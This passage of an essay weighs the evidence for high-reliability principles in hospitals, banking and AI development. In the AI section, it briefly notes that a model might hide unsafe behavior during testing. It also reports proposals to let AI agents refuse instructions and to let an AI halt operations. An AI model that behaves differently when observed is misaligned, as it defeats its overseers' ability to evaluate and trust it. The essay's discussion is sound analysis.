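Vogus and Sutcliffe reply that nurse managers gave lower safety ratings to units with more reported errors and falls, so the reports must partly reflect real safety. This supports their case, but managers see the incident reports and may base their ratings on them. A better defense is that, given Edmondson's effect, if mindful units report a larger share of their errors and still report fewer, the true difference should be even greater than the 2007 study found. This argument fails if nurses who talk mistakes over among themselves feel less need to file a form, which the published data cannot rule out.

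Researchers have also used the scale to study how this work affects staff. Vogus, Cooil and colleagues (2014), in *Safety Organizing, Emotional Exhaustion, and Turnover in Hospital Nursing Units*, found that high safety organizing went with about 8 percent less exhaustion among nurses on units with many adverse events, but about 29 percent more on units with few. The exhaustion figures come from only 28 units, but they fit Weick's idea of a dynamic non-event, since people on a safe ward put in the effort without seeing what it prevents. Across 50 units, higher safety organizing also went with lower turnover the following year.

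### Programs in children's hospitals

Lyren and colleagues (2017) followed a network of American children's hospitals for three years. Thirty-two hospitals supplied data on harms such as infections and pressure ulcers, and 21 took part in work on high-reliability culture. This work aimed to reduce serious safety events, which are departures from proper care that seriously harm a patient. The rate of these events fell by about a third, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. Eight of the nine other harms also became less common.

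The hospitals had volunteered and paid to join, and the study had no control group. AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study (2018), from the US government's patient safety website, therefore says it is unclear whether the program caused the improvement. *Factors Related to Serious Safety Events* (Burrus, Hall and colleagues, 2021) also reports a decline among children's hospitals that share data through a separate patient safety organization. This raises the possibility of a wider trend, though the comparison is imperfect because some hospitals may belong to both groups.

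Researchers later examined 99 hospitals in the first network, adjusting for trends that predated each hospital's joining. Joining was associated with improvement in only three of eight harms: bloodstream infections from central catheters, falls with at least moderate injury, and adverse drug events. The program seems to have done some good, but less than the simple before-and-after figures suggest.

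Hospitals also disagree about what counts as a serious safety event. Poppy, Ziniel and Hyman (2022), in *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children's Hospitals*, asked hospitals in the network to judge seven short cases. In one, a pump delivering a heart drug failed, and the patient's blood pressure dropped before staff restored it. Among hospitals that saw a departure from proper care, 57 percent called it a serious safety event and 42 percent did not. This disagreement makes comparisons between hospitals unreliable. Following one hospital over time avoids part of the problem if its reviewers keep the same standards during the program.

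Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, studied 25 hospitals in the same network at a single point in time. They asked each how far it had progressed in leadership, safety culture and process improvement, then compared the answers with a count of eight kinds of harm. Overall progress was not significantly linked to harm (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05), but each extra point for safety culture was associated with 37 percent lower odds of being in a worse quarter of hospitals for harm.

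This was the only significant result among four related tests on a small sample. Hospitals with more nursing hours per patient also had more harm, probably because they treated sicker children, so comparisons like this can easily mislead. The survey did not measure the five principles directly, so it is weak evidence for or against them.

### The veterans' hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, first tried a high-reliability program at its Truman medical center from 2016 to 2018. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues, 2022) reports that safety culture scores and reporting improved. Mortality and complication rates also improved relative to other veterans' hospitals, but the rate of serious safety events did not change. The improvements in mortality and complications began immediately,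 although the program was meant to work by slowly changing the culture, so something else may have contributed.

A single hospital has too few serious events to show reliably whether a program reduced them. A hospital with 300 occupied beds has about 110,000 patient days a year. At the rates in Lyren's study, it would have about eight serious events a year before the program and six afterwards, and a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

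The agency then extended the program to all its hospitals in stages. Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, compared the 18 facilities that started in 2019 with the other 121. Morales and colleagues report the results most fully. Scores for openness about errors rose by 4.95 points in the early group and 3.25 in the rest. Teamwork scores rose by 4.87 points in the early group and 4.41 in the rest. The early group reported more safety events. Its count of less severe adverse events rose slightly, while the other group's fell. Neither trust scores nor serious safety events differed significantly.

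This is the strongest design of the hospital studies because it has a comparison group. However, 54 of the 121 facilities began the program in 2020, and the other 67, which served as the comparison group, began in 2021. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of starting early much better than the benefit of the program itself. The rise in adverse events may only mean that staff became more willing to report them, but higher reporting does not prove that patients were safer either.

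*Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury rates* covers 124 veterans' facilities and finds no significant link between the high reliability program and staff injuries from lifting or moving patients.

### A striking result in Chicago

In July 2026, Natarus and colleagues published much more dramatic figures from the operating rooms of Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago. *Supporting Safer Surgery*, by Yaster, Peterson and colleagues, describes them in detail. The hospital began its program after a cluster of 13 serious events in 21 months. It paused elective surgery so that staff could discuss safety with executives and hear from patients' families. It also taught staff standard ways to raise concerns and check their work, and trained colleagues as safety coaches.

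Before the program, the Lurie hospital had one serious event for every 2,977 operations. Afterwards it went 39,654 operations without one. At the old rate it would have expected about 13, so chance alone does not plausibly explain the gap. But hospitals that start a program after an unusually bad run tend to improve somewhat anyway, and there was no comparison hospital. Yaster and colleagues call the evidence "compelling". It is good evidence that something at Lurie changed, but much weaker evidence that the same program would work in a hospital with less determined leaders or without a recent crisis.

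### What the reviews can and cannot tell us

*What do we really know about HROs*, a University of Queensland paper, notes that literature searches typically turn up several thousand papers with some focus on high reliability organizations. Very few of these papers test outcomes. An April 2026 review by Morales and colleagues included just eleven healthcare studies from 2016 to 2025. None was a randomized trial, and only three (Lyren's, Sculli's and Sawyer's) tracked patient safety outcomes before and after a program. Earlier reviews with different criteria also found few studies. One found nine on effects in healthcare, and another found five on implementation across all industries.

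In the studies Morales and colleagues reviewed, high-reliability programs often seem to improve staff survey results and reporting, but the evidence on serious harm is mixed. Morales and colleagues conclude that high-reliability practices have a positive effect on patient safety, which is too strong for this set of studies, whose quality they did not assess. Their discussion also lists Sculli's study among those that found fewer serious safety events, although their own table and Sculli's abstract both report no change.

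Even a clear success would not show which part of the program had worked. At Truman, the program included yearly safety assessments, training in root cause analysis and teamwork, daily rounds by leaders, reviews of standard processes and improvement projects on each unit. The children's hospitals combined their culture work with prevention bundles, sets of practices for avoiding a particular harm. Randall and colleagues connect such bundles with sensitivity to operations and reluctance to simplify. But a bundle could prevent infections because staff follow its steps, even if they have not become more mindful.

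None of these studies introduced one principle on its own, so none can show what a single principle, such as deference to expertise, adds by itself. Yaster and colleagues also note research suggesting that hospitals find deference to expertise and commitment to resilience harder to put into practice than preoccupation with failure. A program may therefore include all five principles in name but mostly put one or two into practice. To separate the principles' effects, researchers would have to assign different parts of a program to different units, check what staff actually did, and measure harm without relying on staff reports.

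## How the principles spread to hospitals, business and AI development

### From costly structures to habits anyone can try

The organizations that the Berkeley researchers studied spent heavily on reliability. An aircraft carrier had spare people, duplicate equipment and almost constant training, which few companies could afford to copy. An older list of Weick's, which appears in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), includes redundancy, careful design and training by simulation. The five principles leave most of this out. They describe what people focus on and whom they listen to, so a hospital ward or a sales team can try them without a new budget. That helped the theory spread, but it also let organizations adopt only the cheap practices, such as a daily meeting about what might go wrong, and skip expensive ones such as keeping a spare crew.

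In the 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe argue that ordinary organizations have more in common with an aircraft carrier than it might seem. All organizations hold beliefs about their hazards, take precautions, and accumulate small events that don't fit those beliefs, and in all of them trouble starts small. What counts as a crisis also depends on what people expected. A stopped assembly line kills nobody, but it is a crisis for a supervisor who had taken precautions to keep it running.

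This shows that businesses face surprises that can grow, but not that catching them early is always worth the effort. Weick and Sutcliffe note that in high-risk work the first error may also be the last trial, and they suggest that this is true of every environment. Many businesses can make mistakes and recover, though. A retailer can try a product in three shops, lose a little money if it fails, and learn more than it could have by worrying. The argument for transferring the principles is strongest where mistakes are expensive and hard to undo.

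The first edition, in 2001, presented the principles to business managers. The second put more emphasis on resilience and borrowed the crisis researcher Pat Lagadec's idea that a crisis is an "abrupt and brutal audit" of everything people left unprepared. Weick and Sutcliffe also included rating scales for readers to judge how closely their own organization behaves like a high reliability organization. Complacent managers will probably rate their organizations too highly, so the scales are more useful if people at several levels fill them in separately and then discuss where they disagree.

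By 2015 Weick and Sutcliffe were more concerned with foundations. They agreed with David Allen, a wildland firefighter who had told them that they presumed people in these organizations were already communicating. They gave each principle its own chapter and added cases from museums and fingerprint identification. They also warned that managing the unexpected "is not simply an exercise in going down a checklist," a needed warning because five short principles with rating scales are easy to use as one.

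### Washington Mutual and the hindsight objection

A bank is a fair test of applying the principles to business, because its mistakes can take years to surface and are then hard to reverse. Washington Mutual bought Long Beach Mortgage, a small subprime lender, in 1998, and the bank's compliance staff sampled Long Beach's loans in 2003. An internal flyer had told staff that "a thin file is a good file". One file used a photograph of a mariachi singer as evidence of the applicant's six-figure income, but the singer was a different person.

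The bank's risk officers did object. James Vanasek, the chief risk officer, urged his staff in 2004 to be more conservative because house prices could not keep rising. In 2005 he warned the executive committee that the bank was taking on more risk at exactly the wrong time, and he resigned soon after. His successor, Ron Cathcart, told the chief executive, Kerry Killinger, that a regulator was about to downgrade the bank. Killinger said he didn't like bad news and walked out. From late 2007 the bank kept Cathcart out of board meetings. By then, borrowers had given no proof of income for half of the bank's subprime loans and 90 percent of its home equity loans.

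Weick and Sutcliffe call the 2003 review an early weak signal, but an ordinary compliance check found 108 bad loans out of 270, which is a strong signal by most standards. In 2006 a mortgage insurer, applying its own underwriting criteria, also judged a sample of the bank's loans ineligible for insurance. The bank's main problem was therefore a failure to act on warnings rather than a failure to notice them. Each risk officer answered both to the chief risk officer and to the head of a business unit, and the bank's priorities gave the unit heads more power. The definition of collective mindfulness covers this failure because it includes a capacity for action, but the principles give little help when an executive's strategy depends on ignoring the experts.

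Weick and Sutcliffe anticipate the objection that analyzing a failed bank is like shooting fish in a barrel, and reply that they are trying to create the barrel. Events inside an organization don't come labeled, and the five principles give people categories that help them notice some of those events sooner.

The reply partly succeeds. Vanasek's warnings date from 2004 and 2005, so nobody needed hindsight to see the danger. Yet Vanasek wrote that people had heard so many warnings of a housing bubble that they now ignored them. A bank that acted on the first warnings would have given up years of profitable lending, and its managers could not have known when the bubble would burst. To show that the categories help, Weick and Sutcliffe would need evidence that the categories distinguish the warnings worth acting on from the many that come to nothing.

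### Hospitals and the goal of zero harm

Health care took up the principles more seriously than any other field outside the original industries. An influential version came from the Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 20,000 American health care organizations. Its president, Mark Chassin, and his colleague Jerod Loeb wrote that the five principles would be "unrecognizable in an average hospital's daily work". They concluded in *High-Reliability Health Care* (2013) that hospitals could not simply adopt the principles.

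They gave two reasons. First, if everyone in a hospital suddenly began reporting every error and unsafe condition, the reports would overwhelm the people who had to fix the problems. Medical alarms already show what this might be like. Devices can sound several hundred alarms per patient per day, and perhaps 85 to 99 percent of them signal no danger, so staff turn them down or stop listening. Second, high reliability organizations mostly refine procedures that already work nearly all the time, whereas in hospitals basic safety procedures such as hand washing failed 40 to 60 percent of the time.

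Chassin and Loeb therefore added two things that Weick and Sutcliffe had said less about. Leaders, including the board, must commit to eliminating harm to patients, and hospitals must adopt industrial methods for finding and removing the causes of failure. These and a culture of safety are the three areas of change, which have fourteen components in all. For each component, a hospital can rate itself at one of four stages: beginning, developing, advancing or approaching. The scale stops at "approaching" because Chassin and Loeb knew of no hospital that had achieved high reliability.

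The model gives hospitals a starting point, which the five principles do not. In eight hospitals that used the industrial methods, hand washing rose from 47.5 to 81 percent. But the model leaves out some of the original theory. Chassin and Loeb recommend that hospitals automate a process after redesigning it to be highly reliable, so that it stays that way. This may well be right for hand gel dispensers and drug orders, but it is close to the view that the 1999 paper challenged, that reliability comes from repeating routines.

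The goal of zero harm is a bigger change. Chassin and Loeb quote Weick and Sutcliffe's statement that a high reliability organization is not error-free, and a few pages later ask hospitals to aim for zero harm. The two are compatible because an error doesn't always cause harm. A nurse can catch a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, for example. Chassin and Loeb also have a good reason for the goal, since they want to stop hospitals from settling for modest gains. US airlines were already very safe in the 1990s, and still cut deaths from 13.9 per million flights in 1990–2001 to 1.6 in the following decade.

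A target of zero harm, though, can work against preoccupation with failure. A manager who has promised no harm has a reason to hope that a doubtful case falls outside the definition of harm, and hospitals already disagree about what counts as a serious safety event. A month with no reported harm will look like success, when under the principle people should wonder what they have missed.

The Veterans Health Administration did something similar when it began extending its Truman program to all its hospitals in 2019. It kept the five principles but built the program on three pillars that closely match Chassin and Loeb's areas of change, and it listed a commitment to zero harm among the program's values. The program had not reduced serious safety events at Truman, so the agency expanded it before knowing whether it worked. That is defensible when patients are being hurt, but with more than a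 hundred hospitals still to start, the agency could have randomized their starting order and run the randomized trial that the field still lacks.

### Whether the lessons hold for new technology

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues have objected that the organizations the Berkeley group studied ran well-understood technology and had practiced with it for decades. Navies, for example, had been landing aircraft on ships long before the researchers came aboard. The same habits may not produce the same results with new technology, and this objection matters more as the principles move further from their origins.

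Weick and Sutcliffe could answer that even the best of these organizations don't fully understand their own systems, and that people need to be more alert when they know less. This is true, but each principle also relies on knowledge gained through long practice. People notice a weak signal because it differs from what they have learned to expect, and they can defer to expertise only if somebody has it. In a new field, everything may look slightly odd, and the most confident person may be guessing.

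AI researchers disagree about how far the principles apply to their work. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is too novel for traditional approaches to safety to work. They argue that the conditions behind past disasters, such as constant rush and hostility to bad news, are common in technology companies. Following Leveson, they also stress that accidents can happen when every component works as designed, so a model that passes its tests may still be part of an unsafe system.

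Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points to differences that are harder to dismiss. Researchers lack accident rates for advanced AI and a settled list of the ways it can fail, and a model might hide unsafe behavior during testing. A reactor's instruments can mislead its operators, as at Three Mile Island, but the reactor does not run more safely because an inspector is present. Both positions can be right, because companies can learn from past disasters how to handle bad news and still lack the experience to recognize it.

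### What AI writers have done with the list

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was early to apply the principles to AI. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he argued that people and AI systems in high-risk work must together form a high reliability organization. He kept the original name of the fifth process, underspecification of structures, and suggested that AI systems should keep track of what they and their human operators are each good at, so that problems reach the right person.

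Dietterich also thought that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events and correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms. A team with time to check each match could cope with more than ten false alarms for every correct one, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed could not. This is one of the more useful applications of the theory because it gives a reason not to deploy AI in some settings. Dietterich also proposed that AI should watch the human team for overconfidence and have the power to halt operations, but this would have the same problem if the system raised false alarms as often.

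Dan Hendrycks and colleagues drew mainly on the principle of preoccupation with failure in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They wanted AI developers to study near misses and prepare for failures nobody has seen, but thought AI's novel risks would require more than the best practices of high reliability organizations. They also warned of "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its commitment to safety.

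Navaie turns the principles into rules for research papers, such as inviting hostile reviewers and keeping a register of what remains uncertain. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but it suggests that researchers find it much easier to admit they might be wrong than to have their claims independently checked. Navaie expects some people to treat the rules as boxes to tick, and proposes random spot checks to discourage this.

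Kroll and colleagues are warier of turning culture into a tool. They note that in experiments, assigning someone to play devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic. They think it matters more whether an organization has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that people don't have to win the argument each time. Vanasek and Cathcart were allowed to object at Washington Mutual, but the bank had made no such agreement.

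Other writers apply the principles to the software itself. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, propose but do not test a version for teams of AI agents that write code. To apply deference to expertise, they suggest letting subordinate agents refuse an instruction from the lead agent if the task is unsafe or the subordinates lack the right tools. This keeps the original idea that rank should not determine decisions. Their version of preoccupation with failure is less convincing, because it would give the highest reward when the whole program runs and reduce the rewards for individual steps, which could teach agents to overlook small faults that do not stop the program.

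### Consensus and expertise

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Lyzr make the bolder claim that their system embodies all five principles. The system splits a job into small steps and has several language models attempt each one, usually five times in all. Software groups similar answers and counts them. If the largest group has at least 60 percent of the answers, another model picks the best one from that group. Otherwise the system collects more answers, up to thirteen.

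Patel and colleagues describe this as deference to expertise because "consensus aggregates multiple 'expert' opinions". But voting weighs every answer equally instead of giving more weight to whoever knows most. Suppose five models read a contract, and only one recognizes an unusual exception that removes a limit on liability. The vote is four to one, so the system rejects the only correct answer. At Cerro Grande, a vote between one tired burn boss and several dispatchers would not have sent a crew any sooner.

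They acknowledge that voting fails when no model has the specialized knowledge a task requires, or when the models share a bias. Shared errors do more damage to their figures than they allow. If each model is wrong 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, at least three of five must fail together to produce a wrong majority, which is rare. When the models come from different families, however, Patel and colleagues put the correlation between their errors at about 0.08. Their formula for this case treats the models as sharing one fate 8 percent of the time, and as independent otherwise:

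error rate = 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × (error rate if independent)

| Answers collected | Errors per million, independent | Errors per million, correlation 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | about 1,160 | about 5,070 |
| 13 | about 1 | about 4,000 |

The system's advertised rate is 3.4 errors per million, the standard that manufacturers call Six Sigma. By this formula, the error rate with thirteen answers would be more than a thousand times higher, and going from five answers to thirteen would barely lower it. Voting still beats a single model by a wide margin. It is a form of redundancy, like the duplicate equipment on an aircraft carrier, and it fails when the duplicates share a fault.

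One of their own examples comes closer to the principle. The models split three to two over how serious a security problem was, and the disagreement prompted a review by human security staff, who might know more.

No published study appears to have measured the five principles inside a company that develops AI. Researchers could start by rewording the Safety Organizing Scale for engineers and giving it to teams at several developers. They would also need someone outside those teams to count the incidents, to avoid the problem with self-reported errors that the hospital studies had.
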